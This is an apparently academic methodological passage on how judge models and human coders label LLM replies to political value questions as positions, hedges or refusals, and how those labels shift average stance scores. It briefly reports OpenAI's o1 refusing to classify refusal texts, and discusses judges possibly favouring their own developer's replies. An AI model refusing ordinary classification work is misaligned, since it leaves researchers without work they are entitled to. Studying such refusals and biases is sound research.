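Definitions of refusal that look equivalent can label the same hedge differently. Chalkidis defines a refusal as a reply that refuses to engage with the topic, while Bruinsma and colleagues define it as a reply that refuses or avoids complying with the user's request. The two definitions are nearly equivalent when the user asks for an essay about taxes. But if the user asks "What do you think?", a reply that lists arguments on both sides engages with the topic and avoids the request. It is a 3, not a refusal, under the first definition, but arguably a refusal under the second.

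Judges given identical instructions can still label the same reply differently. Timoneda's two judges disagreed about playful replies on pizza, and on climate change they often disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus was a position or an asserted default. Replies with either label receive a score, so the distinction does not affect where a reply belongs on the scale. Yet Timoneda excludes every reply with disputed labels from the stance analysis, which removed about 11% of the climate replies. Merging the two labels before comparing the judges would have kept many of these replies.

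A researcher can easily measure how much the wording of the judge prompt affects the results. They can write two or three versions that seem to mean the same thing, run each on the same sample of replies and report how much the refusal rate and average score change. The sample should include many hedges and hedged answers, because clear answers will probably get the same label under any reasonable wording.

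Bruinsma and colleagues checked their judge in a different way, without human coders. Two thirds of their prompts told the model which side to argue, so the expected label was known in advance. Averaged over the issues, between 83% and 93% of the texts written to support a proposal were labelled as supporting it, depending on the model, and at least 97% of those written to oppose one were labelled as opposing it. A judge that often confused the two sides could hardly have produced these figures. The check does not show how well the judge recognises hedges, because these prompts gave the models little reason to hedge. A mismatch can also occur because the model failed to argue the assigned side, not because the judge mislabelled the text.

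### Panels of judges

Labelling each reply with several judge models can make the result depend less on any one of them. Chalkidis took the majority label from three judges: DeepSeek V4 Pro from China, Mistral Large 3 from the EU and Nemotron 3 Ultra from the US. Chalkidis chose models from different regions because a judge's own political leanings could affect its labels.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied whether ten models shift towards the politics implied by a user's wording, for example when a question mentions "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". Three judge models, Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout, scored the open-ended replies on a five-point scale, and the study used the median of their scores.

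The two rules can disagree, especially when one judge sees a refusal:

| Labels from three judges | Majority label | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 5 | None, so the reply drops out | 3 |
| 3, refusal, refusal | Refusal | 3, if the program ignores refusals |

The third row is a likely result for a hedge. A median needs numbers, so the researcher has to decide how to handle refusal labels before computing it. If the program skips them, a single judge can put a reply on the scale even though the other two labelled it a refusal. A safer procedure is to take a majority vote on whether the reply has a position, and then the median of the scores from the judges who found one. Averaging can also produce a score that no judge gave, such as the 2.5 for the bare "Yes" about Nazism.

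The choice of judge affects some statistics more than others. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, the estimated effects of wording and of slanted premises differed by only 0.09 points on average between a single judge and the panel's median, and all 60 effects calculated with one judge at a time were positive and significant. The study also counted reversals, in which two wordings of the same question put a model on opposite sides. For the seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the panel found reversals in 9.8% of the open-ended pairs, but individual judges found between 7.8% and 20.5%. Small differences in scoring can have little effect on an average but still create or remove a reversal when a score is near the middle of the scale, where judges have to place hedges and weak opinions.

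Chalkidis also found that the judges' labels produced similar averages. DeepSeek deviated most from the other judges, but using its labels alone changed GPT 5.4 mini's average by only 0.07 points per setting, and by 0.32 at most. These figures slightly understate DeepSeek's distance from the other judges, because the majority included its own vote. A panel also cannot remove an error that all its members share, such as treating "As an AI" as a refusal.

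### Judges that score their own developer's models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it or a related model wrote. When judges grade quality, they give that text higher grades. A stance scale has no better or worse end, so the bias would have to be subtler. For instance, a judge might label the kind of disclaimer it would write as neutral, but label other models' disclaimers as refusals.

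The studies differ in how exposed they are to this. None of the judges Chalkidis used shares a developer with either of the two models tested. Bruinsma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their only judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the six models it judged. All three judges used by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues were among the ten models tested. Timoneda's two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were among the six models tested. Because Timoneda keeps only the labels on which both judges agree, either judge can keep one of its own replies out of the stance analysis by labelling it differently from the other judge.

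Timoneda repeated the analysis with each judge alone, which allows a rough test for self-preference. One judge labelled more replies on abortion as refusals than the other did for five of the six systems. For the sixth, Gemma, both judges labelled 100% of the replies as refusals.

| System | Refusal rate, stricter judge | Refusal rate, more lenient judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
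| Claude | 92% | 87% | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 72% | 4 |
| Mistral | 77% | 73% | 4 |
| Grok | 85% | 82% | 3 |
| GPT | 9% | 7% | 2 |
| Gemma | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If the judges treated their own replies specially, the differences for Claude and GPT should stand out from the rest. They don't, so the pattern looks more like a general difference in strictness. The test is crude because it covers one topic and would miss a bias that both judges share. The Swedish study has only one judge, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

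A study's design can also limit the effect of a judge's errors. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compare how each model replies to two wordings of the same question. If a judge places all of its own replies half a point too far to one side, the error is the same for both wordings and cancels out in the difference, but it would remain in a ranking of the models by average position.

Hiding from the judge which model wrote a reply is an easy precaution. The prompts of Timoneda and Chalkidis already do this by calling the author only "an AI assistant" or "a language model". The reply can still reveal the model, for example by including its name or developer. A program can replace such names before the judge reads the text, but it cannot easily disguise a familiar style, so judges from developers outside the study are still safer.

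## How often the classifiers agree with each other and with people

Before checking whether a judge model is right, a researcher can check whether a second judge gives the same labels. Timoneda did this for every reply in the study, including three replies on gun control that the scripted user asked for at the end of each abortion conversation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same label (position, refusal or default) for 93.9% of the 27,828 replies, with a kappa of 0.885. Both judges also scored 16,076 replies from 0 to 10, and the correlation between their scores was 0.923. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

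These totals cover six very different topics. The figures in the table below are Timoneda's, except for chance agreement, which is calculated from the published agreement and kappa.

| Topic | Replies | Same label | Kappa | Chance agreement | Correlation of scores | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5,400 | 95.2% | 0.887 | 0.58 | 0.916 | 0.52 |
| Catalan independence | 5,391 | 93.5% | 0.868 | 0.51 | 0.957 | 0.78 |
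| Climate change | 5,376 | 88.6% | 0.649 | 0.68 | 0.957 | 0.12 |
| Nazism | 2,661 | 98.0% | 0.249 | 0.97 | 0.877 | 0.41 |
| Pineapple on pizza | 3,600 | 93.9% | 0.598 | 0.85 | 0.968 | 0.53 |
| Gun control | 5,400 | 96.2% | 0.926 | 0.49 | 0.400 | 1.44 |
| All | 27,828 | 93.9% | 0.885 | 0.47 | 0.923 | 0.55 |

Gun control was the topic on which the judges agreed most about whether a reply took a position (kappa 0.926) and least about what that position was (correlation 0.400). The reverse was true of climate change, where the judges often labelled statements of the scientific consensus differently but gave nearly identical scores.

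A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores match. If one judge always scored a point higher than the other, the correlation would still be 1. The correlation is 0.957 for both Catalan independence and climate change, but the average gap between the judges' scores is more than six times as large for Catalan independence. The overall correlation of 0.923 probably overstates the agreement, because 45% of the scored replies concern climate change or Nazism, where most replies score close to 10. Two judges can get a high correlation across topics just by scoring those replies high and abortion replies lower.

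### Why 98% agreement gives a kappa of 0.249

The judges had their highest label agreement and their lowest kappa on the same topic, Nazism. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement that chance alone would produce:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.980 − 0.249) / (1 − 0.249) = 0.973

Almost every reply about Nazism takes a position, so two judges who used that label nearly all the time would agree on 97.3% of replies by chance. They actually agreed on 98.0%, a gain of 0.7 percentage points out of a possible 2.7, or about a quarter.

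Khorramrouz and Levy report enough detail to check this calculation on another skewed task, which concerns harmful requests. Two coders judged whether a model had successfully rewritten an offensive text to target a different group. They agreed on 86.76% of the texts, but kappa was only 0.3104, and the formula gives a chance agreement of 0.81. One coder said yes 94.09% of the time and the other 84.93%, so chance agreement can also be calculated directly as 0.9409 × 0.8493 + 0.0591 × 0.1507 = 0.81.

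Timoneda attributes the low kappas on Nazism and pizza to this skew, which does explain why they are so much lower than the raw agreement. But the skew doesn't show that the judges handled the rare labels well. If both judges used the most common label equally often on Nazism, each gave a different label to about 36 of the 2,661 replies. They disagreed on 53 replies in total, so they can have agreed on a less common label for only nine or ten. Among the replies that at least one judge gave a less common label, they therefore disagreed far more often than they agreed.

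The 98% agreement therefore shows that both judges recognise a plain condemnation. The sample contains hardly any hedges about Nazism, so neither the 98% nor the kappa shows whether the judges would recognise one. They agreed on only two refusals.

### Small disputes with large consequences

Timoneda excludes disputed replies from the analysis. They make up only 6.1% of all replies, but they can determine the result for a single model.

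The clearest case is the gap between DeepSeek's two refusal rates on pizza, 0.90 under both judges and 0.18 under GPT-5.5 alone. Both rates come from 50 replies, so GPT-5.5 called 9 of them refusals. The two-judge rate counts only replies on which the judges agree. With at most 9 refusals, it can be 0.90 only if the judges agreed on 10 replies, 9 of them refusals, and disagreed on the other 40. If Claude called all 40 refusals, as Timoneda's account of the dispute suggests, its refusal rate was 98%. These 40 replies are about 1% of all pizza replies, so the 93.9% agreement on the topic does not reveal the problem.

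By the same arithmetic, only one reply received a score from both judges, so DeepSeek's published default position on pizza, an exactly neutral 5.00, must come from that reply. Timoneda makes no claims based on the refusal rates but does describe DeepSeek as the only neutral system.

On abortion, the two judges put Claude's refusal rate at 87% and 92%, which means that one found about 117 answers among Claude's 900 replies and the other about 72. In the 750 replies to users who had revealed their views, the judges agreed on 65 answers and disputed 32 other replies. Including all 32 would increase the number of answers by about half. When a model rarely answers, researchers should compare the number of disputed replies with the number of answers, because disputes look unimportant as a share of all replies.

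On gun control, the judges' scores differed by three points or more on 507 of the 2,323 replies they both scored. The question may partly explain the gap. The user asks whether people should "just have free access to guns", and Timoneda's scale runs from unrestricted access (0) through a right to own guns with meaningful regulation (5) to near-total prohibition (10). A short "no" rules out a 0 but gives little basis for choosing among the higher scores, so one judge could reasonably choose 5 and the other 9.

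One of Timoneda's five main findings depends on these scores. Grok's gun-control replies seemed to follow the user's views on abortion, with the score rising by 0.27 points for each step from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. With Claude's labels alone, this effect is no longer statistically significant. Timoneda writes in the main text that the few results that change under a single judge are not treated as findings, but the appendix lists this one among the results that change.

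### The check against a human coder

Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so Timoneda also compared their scores with the hand scores for the pilot study's 700 abortion replies. Timoneda had scored the replies in two passes and then dropped 33, including 15 whose two scores differed by at least two points and 4 marked as doubtful. The remaining 700 are therefore slightly easier to score than the full set.

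The judges excluded 555 of these replies, 527 as refusals and 28 because the judges' labels differed. The coder had scored nearly all of them 5 or 6. Timoneda concludes that the coder saw the excluded replies as neutral, which is broadly right if neutral means the study's preregistered range of 4 to 6. The sixes imply a slight lean, but this may be partly because the coder and the judges used the scale differently. The coder also scored the remaining replies about half a point higher than the judges did.

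The main text mentions 700 replies and reports a correlation of 0.74 with the human coder, but the correlation can only cover the 145 replies that the judges scored. The table below gives the results for these 145. The weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

| Compared with the coder | Correlation | Within one point | Exact match | Weighted kappa | Average difference |
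|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both judges | 0.74 | 78% | 28% | 0.71 | −0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.70 | 79% | 35% | 0.60 | −0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.71 | 90% | 46% | 0.66 | −0.40 |

Averaging the judges' scores improves the correlation but produces fewer close matches than either judge alone, because the average of two whole numbers can end in a half. If the coder gives a 7 and the judges give a 6 and a 5, the average is 5.5, which is 1.5 points away even though one judge was within a point.

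The judges gave lower scores than the coder mainly because the scoring guide places "legal with limits" lower on the scale than the coder did. This difference in definitions would not distort a comparison between models if it affected all of them equally.

The pilot model never argued for restricting abortion, so the coder used only the upper half of the scale. A narrow range usually lowers a correlation, so 0.74 may understate how well the judges' scores track a human's on varied replies. The lack of replies opposing abortion also means that nobody has checked how the judges score them, though the study's findings about Grok and DeepSeek depend on such replies.

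The most serious limitation is that the coder never labeled replies as answers, refusals or hedges. A score of 5 could mean a hedge or a middle position the model stated as its own, and the hand scores don't show which. The check therefore compares only scores, and there is no human reference for the first and more consequential decision of whether a reply takes a position at all. Timoneda acknowledges that the main study's replies still need to be hand coded.

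### Where human coders disagree

Other studies do have human labels for refusals. These are mostly for refusals of harmful requests, but they still show which replies people find hard to classify.

Khorramrouz and Levy had two graduate students from outside the research team sort 500 replies into refusals, partial refusals (which comply with reservations) and compliance. The coders agreed on 95.8% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.8435. Of the replies that at least one coder labeled a refusal, 97.21% got that label from both. The same measure was 78.57% for compliance and only 48.57% for partial refusals.

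These percentages and the F1 scores of the study's automatic classifier are enough to calculate the underlying counts. After the classifier's keyword step, each model labelled its own remaining replies.

| Label | First coder | Second coder | Both coders | Classifier | F1 between the coders | F1 of the classifier against each coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 421 | 427 | 418 | 433 | 0.99 | 0.98 and 0.98 |
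| Partial refusal | 25 | 27 | 17 | 48 | 0.65 | 0.55 and 0.53 |
| Compliance | 54 | 46 | 44 | 19 | 0.88 | 0.52 and 0.58 |

The coders disagreed on 21 replies. Partial refusal was one of the two labels in 18 of these disagreements, though it made up only about 5% of the coders' labels. The other label was refusal in nine of the 18 and compliance in nine. In the remaining three disagreements, one coder chose refusal and the other compliance.

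The closest evidence on value questions is the hand coding by Röttger and colleagues. Their two coders agreed perfectly on disclaimers of opinion but much less on what else the replies did.

Coders also disagree when every reply is a refusal but the labels are more detailed. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues collected refusals from public datasets used to train chat models and sorted them by reason into 16 categories. The reasons include legal compliance, privacy and missing information, so most of the replies don't concern values. Four coders independently labelled 501 of the refusals and could assign several categories to each. All four chose the same single category for 27% of these, and together they used at least four different categories for 10.2%.

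Unanimity is a strict standard, because one coder who adds a second category breaks it. At least three of the four coders chose the same category for more than 70% of the replies. The sample was also unusually hard to classify. Von Recum and colleagues picked it for variety, and many of the refusals gave no reason (for example, "Sorry, I can't help with that"), so the coders had to infer one from the request.

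The next table lists these results alongside those of earlier studies. The percentages are not directly comparable because the studies differ in their tasks, number of labels and share of easy replies.

| Study | Replies | Labels | Comparison | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timoneda | Value questions | Position, refusal, default | Two judges | 27,828 | 93.9%, kappa 0.885 |
| Timoneda | Value question (abortion) | 0 to 10 | Average of two judges and one coder | 145 | 78% within one point, weighted kappa 0.71 |
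| Röttger and colleagues | Value questions, no valid option chosen | One side, both sides, refusal, none of these | Two coders | 100 | 82%, kappa 0.66 |
| Röttger and colleagues | Value questions, prompts that demand a stance | Agree, disagree, neither | GPT-4 and coders | 200 | 99% and 100% for two models |
| Quan and colleagues | Harmful requests | Refusal, compliance | Two coders | 200 | 90.5%, kappa 0.81 |
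| Quan and colleagues | Harmful requests | Refusal, compliance | Fine-tuned judge and coders | 200 | 90%, kappa 0.80 |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | Harmful requests | Refusal, partial refusal, compliance | Two coders | 500 | 95.8%, kappa 0.84 |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | Harmful requests | Refusal, partial refusal, compliance | Classifier and each coder | 500 | 91.8% and 92.4% |
| von Recum and colleagues | Refusals in training data | 16 reasons | Four coders | 501 | Unanimous on 27% |
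| von Recum and colleagues | Refusals in training data | 16 reasons | Best judge and majority of coders | 501 | 52% |

Agreement is high on clear refusals and clear stances but lower on replies that mix content with reservations. This evidence comes mainly from two studies, and the one with more detailed counts concerns harmful requests. Agreement on the 16 reasons is also low, but because those labels overlap and give coders more ways to disagree. A value questionnaire is likely to have both problems, since its replies often combine a disclaimer with an opinion, and a five-point scale with extra labels for hedges and refusals has seven categories.

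### What a judge's error means when coders disagree

Calling a judge's label an error assumes that there is a correct label. When coders disagree, the correct label depends on how the researcher combines their votes. Von Recum and colleagues make this choice explicit. They calculate the share of coders who call a reply a refusal,

p = (coders who call it a refusal) / (all coders),

and count the reply as a refusal if p reaches a chosen threshold. If four coders split evenly, the reply is a refusal at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75, so a judge that labels it a refusal is right under one rule and wrong under the other.

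They trained a small classifier on embeddings of synthetic refusals. Its label matched the majority of coders on 52.47% of the replies, slightly more than the best judge model, and matched at least one coder on 78.08%. More than half of its apparent errors were therefore labels that a trained coder had also chosen.

A fairer test of a judge compares its agreement with the coders to the coders' agreement with each other. In the toxin study, the fine-tuned judge had a kappa of 0.80 against the coders' settled labels, and the two coders had a kappa of 0.81 with each other before they settled their differences. By that measure, the judge did about as well as another person would. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because the settled labels contain fewer mistakes than either coder's original labels.

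The model judges tested by von Recum and colleagues agreed with the majority less than any of the four human coders did, though the best judges were only slightly behind the weakest coder. All the judges were models from 2024, so newer ones may now match people. OpenAI's o1, one of that year's newer models, could not be used because it often refused to classify the refusals. A judge can therefore add its own refusals to the data, and the program needs a separate code for them.

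Based on the counts from Khorramrouz and Levy, the classifier's F1 scores on partial refusals (0.55 and 0.53) are not far below the 0.65 the coders reached with each other, so much of the apparent error reflects a category that people also find unclear. On compliance, the coders agreed well (0.88) but the classifier scored only 0.52 and 0.58, so those errors come mostly from the classifier.

Most of the classifier's errors overstated refusal. Of the 54 replies that the first coder labelled compliant, the classifier labelled 27 as partial refusals and 8 as refusals. It also labelled 5 of that coder's 25 partial refusals as refusals, and missed only one reply that the coder had labelled a refusal. According to Khorramrouz and Levy, the models treated parts of compliant replies as signs of refusal when the human coders did not. On a value questionnaire, mistaking a plain answer for a hedged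 one does little harm, because both count as answers. Mistaking either for a refusal removes a position from the data, which happened with 13 of the 79 replies that the first coder labelled compliant or partial refusals.

The classifier's overall scores obscure this pattern because at least 84% of the replies were refusals, which are easy to recognise. Its weighted F1 is about 92%, close to the coders' agreement of 95.8%. Calculated from the counts, the classifier's kappa is 0.69 against one coder and 0.70 against the other, compared with 0.84 between the coders.

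Asking coders or judges how confident they are does not reliably identify the hard cases. Von Recum and colleagues discarded the confidence ratings they collected because the models' ratings were high throughout and the coders rarely changed the default of 100. Having several people label the same reply works better, as long as the researcher keeps their separate labels. If the researcher removes disputed replies, the sample can only show how the judge performs on the easy ones.

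### Consistency and accuracy

A judge is consistent if the label stays the same when a researcher runs it again, rewords its instructions slightly or replaces it with a similar model. It is accurate if its labels match a reference the researcher has reason to trust. A very inconsistent judge can't be accurate, but a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time. The bare "Yes" about Nazism was noticed because the judges gave it different scores. If both had given it a 5, they would have agreed perfectly on a wrong score.

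Judges may also agree because they share biases. Von Recum and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini agreed unusually closely, and suggest that similar training data gave them similar biases. Timoneda reduces this risk by using judges from two developers. But both judges received the same instructions, and an ambiguity in those instructions can lead two very different models to the same wrong label. The kappa of 0.885 between Timoneda's judges is higher than any kappa between human coders in the table. The ownership rule could be unusually clear, or the judges could share an interpretation of it that people would not. Human labels for the same replies would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

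The human labels must also be independent of the judge's. To save time, von Recum and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest labels for a larger set of 8,650 refusals, and one person checked and corrected them. People may accept a plausible suggestion when they would otherwise have chosen a different label, so agreement between such labels and a judge would partly measure the judge's influence. For the 501 refusals labeled by four coders, the researchers discarded the earlier labels and did not show the coders GPT-4o's suggestions.

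Most of the evidence on value questions concerns consistency. Timoneda compared two judges, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared single judges with a panel. The tests of accuracy are narrower. Röttger and colleagues checked GPT-4 on texts whose prompts demanded a clear stance, and Bruinsma and colleagues checked mainly whether their judge could tell the two sides apart. None of these tests measures how often a judge mistakes a hedge for an answer, or a hedged answer for a refusal, when a model responds to an ordinary value question.

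## How misread hedges move the average score

When a classifier mistakes hedges for answers, a model's average score may stay the same or move by more than a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect depends on how many hedges the model writes for each answer and what scores the misread hedges receive. It also depends on how the researcher handles replies that the classifier correctly labels as non-answers, a choice that changes the score even if every label is right.

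### What each rule for non-answers estimates

Suppose a model replies to 100 items on a scale from 0 to 10. It answers 40 of them, with an average score of 7, and hedges on the other 60. The table shows what a researcher would report under four common rules.

| Rule for the 60 hedges | Reported result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 7.0 | The model's positions on the items it answered |
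| Score them at the midpoint | 5.8 | The average slant of all replies, if a hedge counts as balance |
| Ask again until an answer comes | Depends on the new answers | The positions the model takes when someone insists |
| Report them separately | 40% answered, average 7.0 | How often the model takes a position, and which one |

Dropping hedges leaves fewer questions in the average, and models rarely skip questions at random. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models a short biography of an invented user followed by a survey question. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 72% of the questions about abortion but only 4.5% of those about Gaza and 2.5% of those about Ukraine. An average over its first-attempt answers would reflect its positions on the two wars much more than its position on abortion.

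Scoring hedges at the midpoint keeps every item but pulls the average towards the middle. If h is the share of non-answers and m is the average of the answers, the reported score on a scale from 0 to 10 is

score = 5 + (1 − h)(m − 5)

A model that hedges on every item scores 5, the same as a model that calls every issue evenly balanced. A model that hedges on most items can't score far from 5, whatever it answers on the rest. In Wachter and colleagues' study, 92.55% of ChatGPT 3.5's replies were non-answers. If they had scored those as 0 on a scale from −2 to +2, its average would have been within 0.15 of zero even if all its other replies had been at the same extreme.

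David Rozado's rule of choosing an answer at random after ten failed attempts amounts to midpoint scoring with added noise, because random choices from a symmetrical set of options average out to the midpoint.

Repeating an item until the model answers it changes how much each item counts toward the average score. Suppose a model answers one item in nine out of ten attempts, with an average score of 8, and another in one out of ten, with an average of 4. A researcher who asks each item ten times and drops the hedges can expect nine answers to the first item and one to the second, which would average about 7.6. A researcher who repeats each item until the model answers it gets one answer to each, and the expected average is 6. The second method gives both items equal weight, which is usually how a questionnaire is meant to be scored.

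This reasoning assumes that the researcher repeats the same prompt, but a prompt that insists on an answer may get a different answer. In Timoneda's conversations about Catalan independence, DeepSeek's model took a position in 19% of its replies to the first question, but in 95% and 97% of replies to the two follow-ups that pressed for a direct answer. On a scale where lower scores are more unionist, Grok's answers to strongly unionist users averaged 2.80 at the first question and 1.23 at the second follow-up. Only five of Grok's first replies took a position, compared with 45 at the second follow-up, so the change could come from the pressure or from the small first sample, but in either case the published score depends on how persistently the researcher asks.

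Rewording the prompt is also risky. Röttger and colleagues asked two models about the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test in ten nearly identical wordings, for example replacing "opinion" with "view". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions and Mistral 7b on 14. Both models are now old, but the results show that rewording a prompt to recover a missing answer could reverse the answer instead.

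Reporting non-answers separately avoids giving them a place on the scale. Wachter and colleagues do this with two statistical models, one for whether a language model avoids a statement and one for the direction of the replies that take a position. The first has the form

P(non-answer) = exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β)))

where θ is the language model's general tendency to avoid positions. The value β differs between statements, and a higher β means that only a more avoidant model is likely to avoid the statement. The value α sets how sharply a statement separates avoidant models from the rest. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would allow negative probabilities and is presumably a misprint.)

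Separate results are useful only if the researcher also interprets them separately. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is far less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed because it so often avoids taking a position. But a model can avoid 92.55% of statements and still lean heavily to one side on the rest. The avoidance rate indicates how often users will encounter a political position, but not which position.

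### How far misread hedges shift the average

Suppose the researcher intends to drop all hedges, but the classifier lets some through as answers. Let A be the number of answers and m their average, let H be the number of hedges, and let q be the share of hedges that the classifier wrongly admits, with an average score of s. The classifier then passes on A + qH scores, which add up to Am + qHs. The reported average is

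(Am + qHs) / (A + qH)

Subtracting the correct average, m, gives the shift:

shift = qH(s − m) / (A + qH)

The table applies this to the model with 40 answers and 60 hedges. In the last two rows, the classifier misreads 15 of the hedges as answers, so q is 0.25.

| What happens to the hedges | Calculation | Reported average |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher drops all 60 | 280 / 40 | 7.0 |
| The researcher scores all 60 at 5 | (280 + 300) / 100 | 5.8 |
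| The classifier admits 15 and scores them 5 | (280 + 75) / 55 | 6.45 |
| The classifier admits 15 and scores them 8 | (280 + 120) / 55 | 7.27 |

Misread hedges raise or lower the average depending on whether they score above or below the real answers. If the real answers average 7, hedges scored 6 lower the average even though they lean the same way. If the hedges also score 7, the average stays correct despite the classifier's 15 mistakes, so a plausible average is no evidence that the labels are right.

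The score a misread hedge gets depends on the type of classifier. A judge model will often assign the midpoint, which makes an opinionated model look more moderate. Pattern extraction can pick any option whose wording or number appears in the reply. Some non-answers also lean to one side, like the 22 one-sided replies in the sample that Röttger and colleagues coded by hand.

The ratio of hedges to answers matters as much as the classifier's error rate. Suppose a classifier misreads 10% of hedges as answers and scores them 5, while the real answers average 7. The average falls by 0.01 if the model hedges on 5% of items, by 0.26 if it hedges on 60%, and by 0.95 if it hedges on 90%. An error rate that seems small in a validation study can therefore shift the average a lot for a model that rarely answers.

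Timoneda's pilot study gives realistic values for the formula. The human coder's scores average 7.01 for the 145 abortion replies that the judges scored and 5.38 for the 555 that they excluded. If the judges had also scored a tenth of the excluded replies, and given them scores like the coder's, the average would have dropped by 0.45 points to 6.56. Scoring all of them this way would have lowered it to 5.72. The pilot covers one topic and one system, and strongly conservative users account for 313 of the 700 replies, so another study could have quite different values.

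### When the classifier discards hedged answers

The opposite error is to treat a hedged answer as a refusal. Let D be the number of answers the classifier discards and d their average. If the researcher drops refusals, the shift is

shift = D(m − d) / (A − D)

Discarding answers at random would leave the average about the same, but hedged answers may well be milder than plain ones, because a model that qualifies its view may also avoid the strongest options. If so, discarding them makes the model look more extreme than it is. For example, if 40 answers average 7 and the classifier discards 10 hedged ones that average 6, the remaining 30 average 7.33.

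The same mistake has the opposite effect under midpoint scoring. The 10 discarded answers count as 5 instead of 6, so the average of all 100 replies falls from 5.8 to 5.7.

The two errors can occur together and partly cancel out. If a classifier counts 15 hedges as answers scoring 5 and discards 10 hedged answers scoring 6, the average is 6.56. If it made only the first error, the average would be 6.45, which is further from the correct 7.0 despite fewer mistakes.

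### Comparing models that hedge at different rates

Two models can get different scores even when their answers have the same average. In the next table, both models' answers average 7, but one model hedges on 5% of items and the other on 60%.

| How the hedges count | Model that hedges on 5% | Model that hedges on 60% | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| All score 5 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
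| The classifier admits a quarter and scores them 5 | 6.97 | 6.45 | 0.52 |

In the last row, the classifier has the same error rate for both models, but the comparison is still unfair because the second model produces twelve times as many hedges. The gap can widen further if the error rates differ. For example, if the second model's hedges are harder to recognise and the classifier counts half of them as answers, that model's average drops to 6.14 and the apparent difference grows to 0.83.

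Midpoint scoring can also hide differences between models. A model whose answers average 6 and which hedges on 10% of items scores 5.9, the same as a model whose answers average 8 and which hedges on 70%.

These problems are especially serious when researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to reply to users, first with examples of good replies and then with people's rankings of alternative replies. Hedging is partly a product of post-training because, as Timoneda points out, the developers' rules for these rankings cover when a model should answer a political question, stay neutral or decline.

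If the two models in the table were a base model and its post-trained version, post-training would have left the model's answers at 7 and made it hedge on more items. Midpoint scoring would make this look like a shift in the model's views from 6.9 to 5.8. A researcher should describe the change in behaviour as more hedging rather than more moderate views.

The base and post-trained versions of a model also fail to answer in different ways. In Timoneda's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. On a value questionnaire, a continuation like this is neither a position nor a hedge, but a classifier that must choose one of the item's options will still give it a score. These misread continuations could distort the base model's average, just as misread hedges could distort the post-trained model's. Researchers need a separate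 label for text that doesn't respond to the item.

Dropping non-answers can also make a comparison unfair. Suppose a base model scores 9 on five items and 5 on five others, for an average of 7. After post-training, it answers the first five as before but hedges on the other five. The average of its answers rises to 9, although none of its positions has changed.

Wachter and colleagues show that training can strongly affect the rate of non-answers, although they did not test base models. They took two post-trained chat models and trained each further on liberal or conservative texts.

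| Model | Non-answers before further training | After liberal training | After conservative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

With midpoint scoring, the original ChatGPT would look more centrist than either of its retrained versions, even if the few positions it took were just as one-sided as theirs. Both models are old and the study was a pilot, so the exact rates matter less than the size of the change.

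### Abortion scores with refusals left out or scored at 5

Timoneda calculated every system's scores twice, once leaving out refusals (which here include hedges) and once scoring them at 5. The abortion scale runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

DeepSeek's average of about 0.1 for strongly conservative users is based only on the 16% of its replies to them that took a position. If refusals are scored at 5, the average rises to about 4.2, which is within the study's neutral range of 4 to 6. A reader who saw only the second figure would not know that nearly all the replies that took a position supported a near-total ban.

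The average score hides Grok's conservative answers in the same way. Grok took a position in 14% of its replies to strongly conservative users, again with an average of about 0.1. Its answers to strongly liberal users averaged about 4, which is still slightly on the restrictive side. Scoring refusals at 5 changes the two averages to about 4.3 and 4.8, which makes Grok look centrist and as if it treats both groups alike.

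The effect also appears in the slope, which measures how much a system's score rises with each of the four steps from a strongly conservative to a strongly liberal user. A positive slope means the system adapts its answers to the user's politics. If a system answers all groups equally often, scoring refusals at 5 should multiply the slope by the share of replies that take a position. The fourth column of the table shows this prediction, calculated from Timoneda's published counts.

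| System | Replies that take a position | Slope, answers only | Predicted slope, refusals at 5 | Actual slope, refusals at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 92% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 1.53 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Mistral | 20% | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Grok | 17% | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Claude | 9% | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The prediction is close for every system except Mistral, whose actual slope is more than twice the predicted one. Mistral's model answered strongly liberal users 31% of the time and strongly conservative users 9% of the time, and its answers to all groups favoured legal abortion. Replies to liberal users therefore scored above 5 more often, and replies to conservative users scored exactly 5 more often, which adds to the slope even if the answers themselves don't differ between groups.

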